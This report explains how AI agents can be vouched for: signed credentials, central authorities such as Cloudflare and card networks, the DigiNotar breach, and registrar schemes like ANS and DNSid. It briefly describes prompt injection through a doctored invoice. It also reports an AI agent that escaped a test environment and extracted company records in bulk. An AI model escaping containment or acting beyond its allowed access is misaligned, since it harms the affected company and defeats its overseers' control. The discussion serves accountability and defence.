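# Who vouches for an AI agent: central authorities, federated registrars, webs of trust and public logs

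## What has to be vouched for, and how a signed credential works

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions on other systems, often without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to buy supplies, book travel, answer customers and write code. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it. Its principal is whoever it acts for, who may be someone other than the operator. For example, when a travel company's agent books a flight for a customer, the company is the operator and the customer is the principal. The relying party is the service or agent that receives the agent's request and must decide whether to accept it.

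Inside a single organisation that decision is manageable, because the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it touches. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how controls move out of the deploying organisation's reach, toward shared rules and public infrastructure, once agents deal with other organisations' systems. A relying party in another company cannot inspect the agent. It receives messages over a network, and anyone can write a message that claims to come from a well-known firm. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) points out that two prominent protocols for agents, the Model Context Protocol (which connects models to tools) and A2A (which lets agents negotiate and delegate tasks), leave open who an agent is and whether to trust it.

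Somebody therefore has to vouch for the agent's claims. A vouching body is anyone who signs a claim about an agent so that others can rely on it. A credential is this signed claim, tied to a secret key the agent holds.

### A $50,000 payment

Courtney and colleagues propose tying each agent to an internet domain name. Their draft begins with a hypothetical case in which someone tells a company's payment agent to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The invoicing agent provides a web address with a valid certificate, the kind browsers use to open secure connections. The payment agent must decide whether the agent at that address belongs to the supplier.

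An attacker can register a look-alike domain and obtain a genuine certificate for it. The payment agent can also misplace its trust in the real supplier. Suppose the supplier's agent passed a security audit, and the supplier then replaced the model behind it without telling anyone. The certificate is still valid and the agent still responds at the same address, but its software is no longer what the auditors examined.

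The look-alike domain misrepresents who operates the agent, and the unannounced update makes an old claim about the model untrue. Another failure is possible even if the agent belongs to the supplier and runs the audited model. It could ask for the money to go to a new bank account when nobody at the supplier has given it permission to change account details.

### Who is placed to know each claim

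Of the three claims (operator, model and permissions), existing institutions are best equipped to check the claim about the operator. The operator knows that it runs the agent, and outsiders can confirm this with ordinary evidence such as a company register, a contract or control of a domain. The operator also rarely changes.

It is harder to verify which model an agent uses. An operator that runs the model on its own machines knows which one it installed. An operator that rents a model over the network knows which one it requested, but only the provider can see which one answered. The relying party sees only the output. The model's name is also not enough to determine how an agent will act. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model together with a harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold, which gives it tools, memory and other services. Otsuka,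 Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, add that two deployments of the same model can behave differently because their operators gave them different instructions and tools. A useful claim about "the model" would therefore have to cover much of this configuration too. The closest equivalent in common use is the model card, in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card is a disclosure and offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches it.

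Permissions come from the principal, and only the principal knows what it meant to allow. The operator knows what it configured, which may be broader than the principal intended. In the $50,000 case, the supplier's finance office could say whether the invoicing agent may issue invoices and whether it may alter bank details, but that answer could change within hours. A single vouching body is unlikely to have first-hand knowledge of all three matters.

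### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature requires a pair of keys. The agent's software picks a large secret number *d*, the private key, and uses it to compute a public key *Q*, which it can share with anybody. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that Courtney and colleagues set as their default, the public key is *Q* = *dG*. *G* is a fixed, public point on an elliptic curve, and *dG* means *G* added to itself *d* times under the curve's rule of addition. Computing *Q* from *d* is fast, but the scheme's security depends on the assumption that nobody can feasibly do the reverse.

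To sign a message *m*, the software first computes a hash *H(m)*, a short number that serves as a fingerprint of the message and comes out differently if a single character changes. It then picks a fresh random number *k*, takes *r* to be the horizontal coordinate of the point *kG*, and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹ (*H(m)* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *n* is the number of distinct points that repeated addition of *G* produces. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Whoever checks it has *m*, *Q* and the signature, but not *d*. The checker computes the point *s*⁻¹*H(m)G* + *s*⁻¹*rQ* and accepts if its horizontal coordinate, reduced mod *n*, equals *r*. Substituting *dG* for *Q* shows why this works: the sum becomes *s*⁻¹(*H(m)* + *rd*)*G*, which is *kG* again. If anyone alters the message, the two sides no longer match.

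A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly this message, but it does not show who that holder is. A certificate authority (CA) identifies the holder by issuing a certificate that binds the corresponding public key to a name. For the invoicing agent, this works as follows.

1. The agent's software generates a key pair and sends the public key to a CA, together with the domain name it wants certified. The private key stays where it is.
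2. The CA checks the applicant. For the most common type of web certificate, it typically asks the applicant to publish a specified value at the domain, which only someone who controls the domain can do.
3. The CA writes a certificate that contains the name, the public key and an expiry date, and signs it with the CA's own private key.
4. When the payment agent connects, the invoicing agent sends this certificate. The payment agent already holds the CA's public key as a root, a key that it trusts from the start. With it, the payment agent checks the CA's signature, and then it checks the name and the dates.
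5. Certificates are public, so an impostor could send a copy. The invoicing agent must therefore also sign data from this particular connection, which is new each time. The payment agent checks that signature against the public key in the certificate.

A root usually signs the keys of intermediate authorities, which then sign certificates, and the relying party checks every link in the chain. The check can also be mutual. In the design of Courtney and colleagues, two registered agents each present a certificate, so the invoicing agent also learns who is calling.

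The payment agent can conclude that a CA it trusts accepted this key for this domain, and that the party it is connected to holds the matching private key, even though the agent never saw the CA examine the applicant.

Many agents today carry only an API key or a bearer token, a string of characters that opens a service to whoever presents it. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, warn that such strings do not prove identity and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. They argue that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

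### What the check leaves unproved

The attacker with the look-alike domain can complete all five steps without breaking anything, because the attacker does control that domain, the CA is right to certify it, and the signatures verify. The most common type of certificate, domain validation, proves only control of a domain. For other types, the CA also examines the organisation behind the name, but Courtney and colleagues observe that operators rarely use them for agents' addresses. So a credential can be no stronger than the checks the vouching body made before signing it.

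A signed statement also doesn't update when the facts change. If the supplier changes its model the next day, the credential still names the old one. This stale credential continues to verify until it expires or someone withdraws it. Anyone who steals a copy of the private key can also pass the test in step 5, just as the rightful holder would.

Even a true and current credential does not predict how an agent will behave. Otsuka and colleagues write that because the same model can give different outputs to the same input, a credential that verifies what an agent is "cannot guarantee what it will *do*". They also point to prompt injection, in which an attacker redirects an agent by planting hostile text in the material it reads. A doctored invoice could make the payment agent act against its own company even though every credential involved remained correct.

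### Identity, permission and the running copy

The five steps achieve authentication by establishing which key, and so which named party, the service is dealing with. Authorisation determines what that party may do. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software makes a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether a service should allow it. Conversely, a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning which person granted it, which matters for that person's privacy.

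An agent can prove its identity and its authorisation with separate credentials. In the design of Courtney and colleagues, an agent that acts for a human proves its identity with a certificate and the human's authorisation with a delegation token, a signed statement that a principal has given the agent certain permissions for a limited time. When the payment agent contacts its company's bank, the certificate shows that it is the company's agent. A delegation token could show that it may pay this supplier up to $50,000 before Friday. Without the token, the bank would know whose agent was calling but would have no grounds for releasing the money.

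A credential must also specify whether it refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan reports that specialists discussed this distinction at the latest San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, because existing software identifiers had blurred it. The supplier's invoicing agent may be one configuration running as a thousand simultaneous copies, and an intruder may have taken over just one. A credential that names only the software doesn't distinguish that copy from the rest. Systems such as SPIFFE, a framework for giving identities to running programs, issue short-lived credentials after checking properties of the process that requests one. Otsuka and colleagues call this form of authentication mature but narrow, since it confirms that a trusted process is running but gives no assurance about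 what the process will do next.

### Whose signature to accept

In step 4 the payment agent already held a root. The vouching models differ on whose root it should hold and how it should get it. With a central authority, one body, or a hierarchy under it, issues the credentials, and every relying party trusts that body's root. Competing registrars would each check applicants and enter agents in a register, and operators could choose among them. In a federation, organisations vouch for their own agents and accept one another's credentials under agreed rules. A web of trust has no privileged signers. Participants vouch for one another, and a relying party computes how far to trust a stranger from the paths that connect them. Transparency logs, which can work alongside any of these models, put issued credentials on a public, append-only record so that outsiders can catch a vouching body that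 signs something false.

### Where official work stands

No government has settled the matter. Courtney and colleagues see regulators moving toward mandatory verifiable identity for agents, citing the transparency article of the EU's AI Act and a call for comments from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They read a lot into both documents. By their own description, the article covers AI systems that interact with people, and NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked for views and imposed no duties. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August 2026 that US government agencies had no unified system for establishing agents' identity.

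The most direct official effort is a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invited comments from 5 February to 2 April 2026. They asked, among other things, what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should last or change with each task, how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. They proposed building on existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth, which is widely used to grant software limited access. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk.

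Guidance has since appeared in stages. The August post drew on those responses, and in September NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from attackers. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series of posts on 27 October. The centre has also released a summary of the comments, according to the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI". In mid-November it still listed a draft project description as a future step.

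The project's initial scope would not cover the $50,000 payment in any case. Booth and colleagues limit it to agents within enterprises, where an organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources, and say only that later rounds could address public-facing agents.

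## The case for a central authority

With a central authority, one body decides which agents to approve. An agent's operator applies with its own details, a description of the agent and the agent's public key. If the application meets the authority's policy, the authority either signs a credential for the agent to carry or adds the agent's key to an approved list. A shop or bank that receives a request from the agent checks the signature against the authority's root or looks up the key in the list. The authority monitors approved agents and can revoke its approval of any that break the rules.

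Whether a central authority issues credentials or keeps a list affects how well it can withdraw approval from an agent. A relying party can check a signed credential without contacting anyone, but it may accept one that the authority has since withdrawn. Removing an agent from a list takes effect at the next lookup, but the relying party needs access to the authority, or a recent copy of its list, for every decision.

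### Why one body

Suppose 1,000 operators send agents to 10,000 shops. If every shop vets every operator, the shops must make ten million checks, and most small shops have nobody who could do them. With a central authority, the authority vets each operator once and each shop decides once whether to trust the authority, for a total of 11,000 checks and decisions.

A central authority also vets every agent under the same policy, so its approval means the same thing everywhere. When several bodies vouch for agents, an operator rejected by a strict one can apply to a lax one, and relying parties have to learn how strict each one is. A central authority can also gather evidence that no single shop has. An agent that tries a few stolen passwords at each of a hundred shops may look harmless to each shop, but an authority that receives reports from all of them can see the pattern and withdraw approval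 everywhere at once.

When a single authority approves every agent, it is clear who approved one that does harm. The authority cannot blame another vouching body, although whether it must pay for the damage depends on liability law.

Doug Cossa, the intelligence official who said that US agencies lacked a unified identity system for agents, made a version of this case for government in the same August 2026 speech. Cossa described the need as "a common identity system", which Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) paraphrased as a digital "birth certificate" for each agent. Cossa argued that agencies had built their security on giving each user as little access as possible, whereas an agent needs broad access to work independently. Cossa thought agencies could reconcile the two only if they started from a shared way of identifying agents. Cossa's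 office has invested in an identity service and planned to begin pilots in the autumn.

The birth certificate is a good analogy for the claim about the operator, but a poor one for the claims about model and permissions, which are more likely to change. Cossa treats permissions as a separate job, in which agencies control piece by piece what each identified agent can reach.

### Company directories

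Central authorities for agents already work inside single organisations. Microsoft Entra ID is a directory in which a company keeps accounts for its staff and software. Entra's Agent ID feature, now generally available, adds accounts for agents. The company sets up a blueprint, which is a template for one kind of agent, such as a sales assistant, and each deployment of that agent gets its own identity from the blueprint. According to Microsoft, only the blueprint holds the keys and passwords, and it obtains access tokens on the agent's behalf.

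An agent's identity can include a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. If the sponsor leaves the company, the directory can automatically transfer the role, so no agent is left without a responsible human. An administrator can disable every sales assistant agent in one step, or remove a single permission from all of them. Microsoft also offers a ready-made policy that blocks sign-ins from agents rated high-risk.

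Vetting is easy here because the company that keeps the directory also decides which agents to deploy and what they may do, so it doesn't have to rely on an outsider's word. That control also limits the directory's reach. An agent identity can obtain tokens only in the tenant that created it, a tenant being one customer's part of the directory. A software vendor can publish a blueprint to many customers, but each customer's tenant then creates its own local identities from it. In the $50,000 case, a directory entry could give the payment agent access to its own company's accounts, but it would not help the supplier's systems recognise the agent.

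### Card networks

Card networks already connect shops and customers who have never dealt with each other, and Visa and Mastercard have both extended this role to agents. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how merchants can tell "Visa-approved" agents from hostile bots. Under the protocol, which Visa launched in October 2025, an approved agent signs its messages to the merchant. According to Visa, the signed message indicates that the agent intends to look up or buy a specific product and includes data that helps the merchant recognise the consumer. VentureBeat reported at the launch that the merchant, or the company that delivers its web pages, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

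Mastercard says agents must register and pass verification before they can pay through its Agent Pay programme. Retailers can recognise approved agents without writing new code, because the content delivery network in front of their website checks the agent's signature. The agent then enters a one-off code in the ordinary card form at checkout. According to PPC Land, Mastercard's payment tokens record which agent made each purchase.

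A card network can enforce its decisions better than an authority that only keeps a list, because the network also processes the payments. If Mastercard removes an agent from its list and stops honouring the agent's tokens, the agent's purchases fail even at shops that never check signatures.

The approval shows a merchant only that the network accepted this agent and that the agent signed this message. It does not show which model produced the message. The statement of intent comes from the agent, so it cannot prove that the customer wanted the purchase. To prove that, the merchant would need something like a payment mandate signed by the customer. The programmes also have no power over an agent that pays by bank transfer or never pays.

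### Web Bot Auth and Cloudflare's list

Many agents only read pages, fill in forms or compare prices. For these agents, the nearest thing to a central authority is Cloudflare, which protects and delivers roughly a fifth of all websites, according to Tech Policy Press. Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, an open protocol that agents use to sign their requests, and it also keeps a list of the agents it approves. The protocol works without the list, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

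Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation sets out the signing process.

1. The operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed location on its own website. It also signs the directory, so that nobody else can copy it and register under the operator's name.
2. With every request, the agent sends the address of this directory, a fingerprint of its key, the signature, and the times at which the signature starts and stops being valid.
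3. The signature covers the domain that the agent is contacting. If a dishonest shop forwards the request to a bank, the check at the bank fails. A short lifetime, for which a minute is often enough, limits how long anyone can replay the request to the same shop.
4. The website, or a company acting for it, obtains the public key from the directory and checks the signature.

None of this requires Cloudflare's permission. A website can check signatures itself, and Cloudflare will turn off its own verification for customers who prefer to do their own. The check shows that whoever controls the key in that directory signed the request. That may be all a website needs if the directory is on a well-known company's domain, but if the domain is unfamiliar, the website still knows very little about the operator.

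Cloudflare's list is meant to fill that gap. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* announced a category of "signed agents". It covered agents that are directed by end users, comply with Cloudflare's policy, and run on a platform that signs requests with Web Bot Auth. The first four were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose from the payments company Block, and two services that run browsers for agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

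Cloudflare has since merged the category into its general list of verified bots. Its *Verified bots* policy requires an agent to identify itself honestly, by signature or by an older method such as a published list of network addresses. The agent must also behave well, which includes following each site's crawling instructions, keeping its request rate reasonable and not attacking anyone. Cloudflare removes a service from its allowlist if, for example, the traffic does not match the declared purpose or the operator leaves security holes unpatched. If an organisation breaks the rules repeatedly, or follows them with one bot while breaking them with another, Cloudflare may withdraw approval from everything it runs. Lee and Elmore explain in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that the directory can also track badly behaved bots, which lose their verified status.

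Few individual websites could apply the second test, because it draws on the authority's wide view of traffic. Both tests assess the service that sends the requests, but many services act for thousands of people. Cloudflare calls such a service an intermediary and warns that a website may trust the service's operator without trusting all its users. The company is experimenting with forwarding information about the end user. Amazon initially signed all AgentCore Browser customers' traffic with one key, but it plans to give each customer a separate key. A website could then block one misbehaving customer without blocking the rest, though the keys would still not identify individual users.

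### The Legal Entity Identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is the closest thing to a worldwide register of operators. Financial regulators created it after the 2008 crisis, when they had struggled to work out which companies within large banking groups owed money to whom. Each LEI is a 20-character code that identifies exactly one legal entity. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit set up by the international Financial Stability Board, runs the system, and public authorities from many countries oversee it.

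GLEIF accredits other organizations, called issuers, to vet companies, and a company can apply to any issuer that serves its country. The issuer checks the applicant's name, address and registration number against an official source such as the national company register, and records the applicant's parent companies. GLEIF publishes all the records, and anyone can search them for free. Companies are supposed to renew their entries every year, when the issuer checks the data again, but a sizeable share let them lapse.

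The code alone doesn't prove who is using it, since anyone can copy it from the public database. GLEIF therefore created a signed version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI). GLEIF holds the single root and signs credentials for qualified issuers, which sign credentials for companies. Further credentials tie named people to roles in a company, such as finance director. A relying party follows the signatures from the person back to GLEIF. Someone with the authority to appoint an agent could extend the chain by one link by signing a credential for it. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) covers a September 2026 paper in which GLEIF argues that payments by agents depend on verifiable organisational identity of this kind.

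This would help against the look-alike domain in the $50,000 case. The attacker could register a company with a similar name and obtain a genuine LEI for it, but the code would differ from the supplier's. A payment agent would detect the mismatch, however convincing the name, but only if it already had the supplier's LEI on file. An LEI doesn't show that a company is honest, because a fraudulent company that exists on paper can qualify for one. The issuers also don't know which model an agent runs on, so GLEIF's root could support a claim about the model only if somebody else had checked it.

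The LEI system shows that a central authority can delegate vetting and still keep a single root. Delegation makes the records somewhat less uniform, because the quality of each one depends partly on its issuer and on the national register it draws on.

### What happened at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose root all the major browsers trusted. According to the security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the breach, an intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and began issuing false certificates on 10 July. The intruder issued at least 531, for names including Google, Skype and the CIA. All the servers that issued certificates belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's password gave access to them all.

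DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed one for Google's domains and did not alert the browser makers. Someone then used it to intercept connections to Google, including Gmail. Fox-IT identified about 300,000 IP addresses that had encountered the certificate, nearly all in Iran. The interception came to light in late August, when a user in Iran asked about a Chrome warning on a Google forum. Chrome showed the warning because it had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to sign for Google's sites. Other browsers had no such list and accepted the certificate. Within days the browser makers removed DigiNotar's root, and by 20 September the company was bankrupt.

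Google had never been a customer of DigiNotar. That did not protect its users, because a browser normally accepts a certificate for any website from any authority on its list. A site owner can pick the most careful authority in the world, and an attacker can still go to the most careless. If a browser trusts *n* authorities and each has an independent probability *p* of a serious breach in a given year, the probability of at least one breach is

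1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each authority has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 0.1% with one authority and about 14% with 150. These numbers are only illustrative, but browsers do trust well over a hundred roots. One response to DigiNotar was to have authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, where others can spot false ones.

A single authority would leave attackers fewer places to break in, but browser makers could drop DigiNotar only because websites had other authorities to turn to. Even so, the removal was hard on the Dutch state, which used DigiNotar's certificates for many of its online services. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed the update that removed trust in DigiNotar by a week in the Netherlands, so that officials could replace certificates before their systems stopped working. If the only authority for AI agents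 suffered such a breach, relying parties would have to choose between accepting credentials that might be false and refusing every agent.

Central directories also give a few administrative accounts a lot of power. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed a role meant for managing agents in Entra after the security firm Silverfort found that anyone with the role could also take over other software accounts.

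### The gatekeeper objection

Even a secure central authority can misuse its position or serve some operators better than others. In August 2025, *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* (Nemethi, 2025) made this complaint about Cloudflare. Nemethi praises the protocol as the right foundation but objects to Cloudflare's approved list. To be listed, an operator had to apply to Cloudflare, satisfy its policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare would delist an agent whose traffic went quiet. Nemethi accepts that these rules keep the list reliable for Cloudflare's paying customers, but argues that they put new and specialised agents at a disadvantage and strengthen Cloudflare's commercial position. Nemethi proposes a neutral directory that does not depend on any one company. Nemethi has a stake in this, since the group that published the essay offers its own verification service for agents.

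Cloudflare's own account of its review process supports some of the complaint. *BotBase for Operators* (Laxman, August 2026) reports that operators described applying as a "black box" in which they submitted a form and couldn't find out what happened to it. Staff reviewed every application by hand, while the yearly number of new bots grew about sevenfold from 2023. Cloudflare now shows applicants their status and the reasons for a rejection. It has also automated most of the review, so that software confirms the signature or network addresses and passes doubtful cases to a person. Automation makes the process faster and more consistent, but the initial vetting is less thorough. Software can confirm that an operator controls a key, but Cloudflare will mostly have to learn from the agent's later traffic whether the operator described it truthfully.

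Cloudflare has not answered Nemethi by name, but its *Beyond IP lists* (October 2025) comes closest to a reply. It proposes a common format for lists of trusted agents, in which each list is a plain text file with the addresses of operators' key directories. Anyone can publish a list, such as a university vouching for research agents, and a website can import several at once. Cloudflare publishes its own list in this format so that websites can use it on their own servers. In 2026, *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, described the company's position as "one option, not the whole stack". Laxman adds that each website's owner has the final say over which traffic to allow.

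The common format is a good answer to the charge that Cloudflare controls who may vouch, but it does less about the influence Cloudflare has because it already supplies most of these websites. When it proposed the format, Cloudflare was still working to bring outside lists into its own traffic controls. The company also chooses new customers' default settings. Until 2026 these let verified bots through automatically, but as The Decoder reported, access now depends on a bot's category. Since 15 September, according to Cloudflare, new domains block bots in the "Agent" category by default on pages that carry ads. Unless the website owner changes this setting, an agent that has passed both of Cloudflare's tests still cannot open those pages.

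## Competing registrars that tie an agent to a name

ICANN, a non-profit organisation, sets the policy for domain names. For each ending, such as .com, one company called a registry keeps the master list of names, and many registrars compete to sell them. A business can change registrars and keep its name. Several groups want to identify AI agents in much the same way. Relying parties would accept agents from any registrar that follows the common rules.

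Competition between registrars would partly answer the complaint about Cloudflare's list, since an operator that one registrar rejected or delayed could apply to another. It would also limit the damage from a breach like DigiNotar's, because relying parties could drop one registrar without cutting off every agent. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026), an executive at the domain registrar GoDaddy, warns that if companies identify agents through their own protocols, each company's agents will work best with its preferred merchants and payment providers. Sine wants shared infrastructure that no one company controls.

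The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, is a natural base for tying agents to names because each domain name already has only one holder. Competing registrars would not need a new master list to stop two operators from claiming the same name. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* argues for extending DNS and the existing certificate authorities instead of building new systems beside them.

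### Registering an agent with ANS

GoDaddy prefers a design called the Agent Name Service (ANS). Narajala, Huang and colleagues (2025) first proposed it in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* as a universal directory of agents with names modelled on DNS. In version 2, Courtney and colleagues tie each agent to a real domain name and leave the directories to other companies. Suppose the supplier in the $50,000 case wants to register its invoicing agent at invoices.supplier.example.

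1. The supplier's software generates the agent's keys. It sends the registrar the domain name, a version number such as 1.0.0, at least one address where the agent can be reached, and a request for a certificate. The supplier may add a description of the agent and its own Legal Entity Identifier (LEI).
2. The registrar checks control of the domain as a CA does, by asking the supplier to publish a specified value in its DNS records or on its web server.
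3. The registrar obtains two certificates. A public CA signs the server certificate, which is the ordinary web kind and names only the domain. A private CA signs the identity certificate, which names the domain and the version together: ans://v1.0.0.invoices.supplier.example.
4. The registrar signs a record of the registration and enters it in a transparency log. After this, any change to the agent requires a new version number and a new entry.
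5. The registrar sends the supplier the certificates and the text of several DNS records, which the supplier publishes. One record tells clients how to connect, another points to the log entry, and a third contains a fingerprint of the server certificate.

The agent needs two certificates because its address may stay the same for years while its software changes every week. The server certificate remains valid after each update, so customers can keep connecting to the same address and the agent can keep its reputation there. The identity certificate changes with each version. Industry rules forbid public CAs from putting a name that starts with "ans://" in a web certificate, so the registrar needs a private CA for identity certificates. A relying party has to install that CA's root before checking an identity certificate, because browsers and operating systems don't include it.

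Frequent registration could be a burden. Without automation, a developer who fixes one line of code would have to create new keys, prove control of the domain again, install a new certificate and update the DNS records. Courtney and colleagues describe a software kit that does all this with one command. To undo a faulty update, the supplier registers the old code under a new version number.

### Bronze, Silver and Gold

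Each client chooses how thoroughly to check an agent. At the Bronze level, the client checks the server certificate as a browser would. At Silver, it also compares the certificate's fingerprint with the one in the domain's DNS records. At Gold, it also confirms that the registration is in the log. Because the levels describe what a client checked rather than a rating the registrar gives the agent, two clients can reach different levels with the same agent.

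Silver protects against a breached CA. The intruder at DigiNotar could issue a false certificate for Google but could not edit Google's DNS records. If Google had published its certificate's fingerprint there and browsers had checked it, the browsers would have detected the mismatch. The comparison works only if the domain uses DNSSEC, which signs DNS records to protect them from tampering. The registrar warns an applicant whose domain lacks DNSSEC but still registers the agent, and clients then cannot get past Bronze at that step.

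The first two levels, Bronze and Silver, don't check whether an agent is registered. A website with no connection to ANS can pass Bronze, and it can pass Silver if its owner publishes a fingerprint. To confirm that the invoicing agent is registered, a client has to look for the log entry. If the client can't reach the log, Courtney and colleagues have it fall back to the lower checks and record the downgrade. That is reasonable for a price enquiry, but a payment agent about to send $50,000 would do better to wait until it can reach the log.

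The client must also decide which logs to trust. Docs.rs' *ans-verify* documents a library for checking ANS registrations. The library finds an agent's log entry by following the link in the agent's DNS records. Developers can limit it to logs they trust, to prevent an attacker from redirecting it to a server the attacker controls, but by default it accepts any log's address.

### What the registrar does not check

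The attacker with the look-alike domain can register an agent with ANS as easily as they can get an ordinary web certificate, and a client can then verify the impostor's agent up to the Gold level. The payment agent still needs to know which domain belongs to the supplier.

An LEI could supply that link if the registrar verified it. Courtney and colleagues make the LEI optional and mention a separate check of the organisation "when applicable", but don't explain how to do it. An impostor could register with a copied LEI if the registrar didn't check it, so the signed version (vLEI) would be safer.

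The registrar also takes the supplier's version number on trust. If the supplier replaces its model and keeps calling the agent 1.0.0, the old identity certificate still verifies. ANS includes monitors that compare an agent's DNS records and published description with the log, but they do not examine the software it runs. Courtney and colleagues leave proving which software an agent runs to future work. For now, the log can show which version the supplier declared and when, which could help in a dispute if the supplier is caught changing the agent without declaring it.

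Some of GoDaddy's public claims go further. Sine writes that ANS lets a business verify "whether its software matches its registered version" and that agents could confirm what other agents are authorised to do. Courtney and colleagues' registrar can do neither. The project's own website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, claims less and leaves authorisation to applications. TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?* quotes GoDaddy's claim that its badge separates "vetted agents from potentially malicious ones". Unless GoDaddy checks more than the draft requires, the badge shows only that somebody controls a domain and completed the registration.

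Sine also gives the example of a supplier that buys the AI agent its customers use to compare suppliers, then nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. ANS offers some defence, because the registrar rechecks control of the domain at every renewal and new version, and a monitor watches the public record of the domain's holder. But if the supplier bought the whole company behind the agent, that company could remain the registered holder, and neither check would reveal a change.

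Courtney and colleagues compare the registrar to a notary and leave the remaining questions to other bodies. Auditors would vouch for how an operator manages its agents, and scoring services would combine the auditors' reports with the agent's record of transactions and disputes. An operator could raise its score with an LEI or a certificate that names its organisation. A relying party that used the score would have to trust the scoring service as well as the registrar.

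### DNSid and the owner's signature

DNSid does without a registrar for agents. The only registrar involved is the one that sold the domain name. Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, asks the organisation accountable for an agent to publish one signed record in DNS. The record sits under the agent's domain name, with the label "_dnsid" in front, and contains

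- the accountable organisation's domain name
- web addresses for the organisation's public key and the agent's public key
- a pointer to the agent's entry in a log
- a web address that gives the agent's current status
- the organisation's signature over the rest of the record.

A relying party downloads the organisation's key from a website under the organisation's domain and checks the signature. It then looks in the log for the entry that created the agent's identity. Both the organisation and the agent must have signed this entry, so an outsider cannot attribute an agent to an organisation that never accepted it, and an organisation cannot claim somebody else's agent.

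This is useful when an agent runs on another company's domain. Suppose the supplier hires a contractor whose invoicing agent is at invoices.contractor.example. The signed record would name supplier.example as accountable, so the payment agent would only need to know the supplier's main domain. ANS can also cover this case, but the supplier must issue a separate credential authorising the contractor to register the agent.

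DNSid has no field for the software version. Ihsanullah puts more weight on preserving a history of who was accountable. For example, an agent might sign a financial report and then shut down. Months later, an auditor might want to know who was responsible, but the domain could have a new owner by then. The log is meant to show which organisation was accountable and which key was valid on the day the agent signed.

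Ihsanullah leaves it to others to judge whether that organisation is trustworthy. The attacker with the look-alike domain can publish a valid record that names the attacker's own domain as accountable. The domain's registrar may know who bought it, but Ihsanullah notes that finding out may require going through the registrar, the registry or legal process. Identifying the buyer could help the company recover its $50,000, but it would not help the payment agent decide whether to send the money.

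Both designs also depend on agents identifying themselves. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* begins with an incident at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. On 30 October 2026, an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment extracted records in bulk from an internal WorkOS sales tool. WorkOS learned whose agent it was only because the researcher came forward. If the agent had carried a credential, it would have identified the researcher sooner. But to make agents carry credentials, services would have to turn away those without them.

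### Hardware in place of a domain

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) follows the domain market more closely than ANS or DNSid does. A governance authority sets policy and accredits the other participants, registry operators keep the databases, and competing registrars enrol agents. However, the system ties an agent's identity to a piece of hardware and doesn't require a domain name.

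Many computers contain a security chip with a secret key that software cannot copy. The chip's manufacturer certifies the matching public key. To enrol, an agent proves to a registrar that it has access to such a chip. The registry operator then compares a fingerprint of the chip's public key with those already enrolled through any registrar. This is meant to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, by requiring a thousand devices for a thousand hardware-backed identities. Because the check covers every registrar, nobody can enrol the same chip again through a less careful one.

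Drake sorts agents into tiers by their hardware. The "sovereign" tier is for agents with a Trusted Platform Module, a common type of security chip in computers. The "portable" tier uses smart cards, and the "enclave" tier uses the protected area built into some processors. Agents without such hardware join the "declared" tier and build a reputation from a lower starting point. Drake expects this tier to include legitimate agents that run in cloud containers, so a low tier does not imply bad conduct. The registrar issues agents in every tier login tokens in OpenID Connect, a format many online services can already check.

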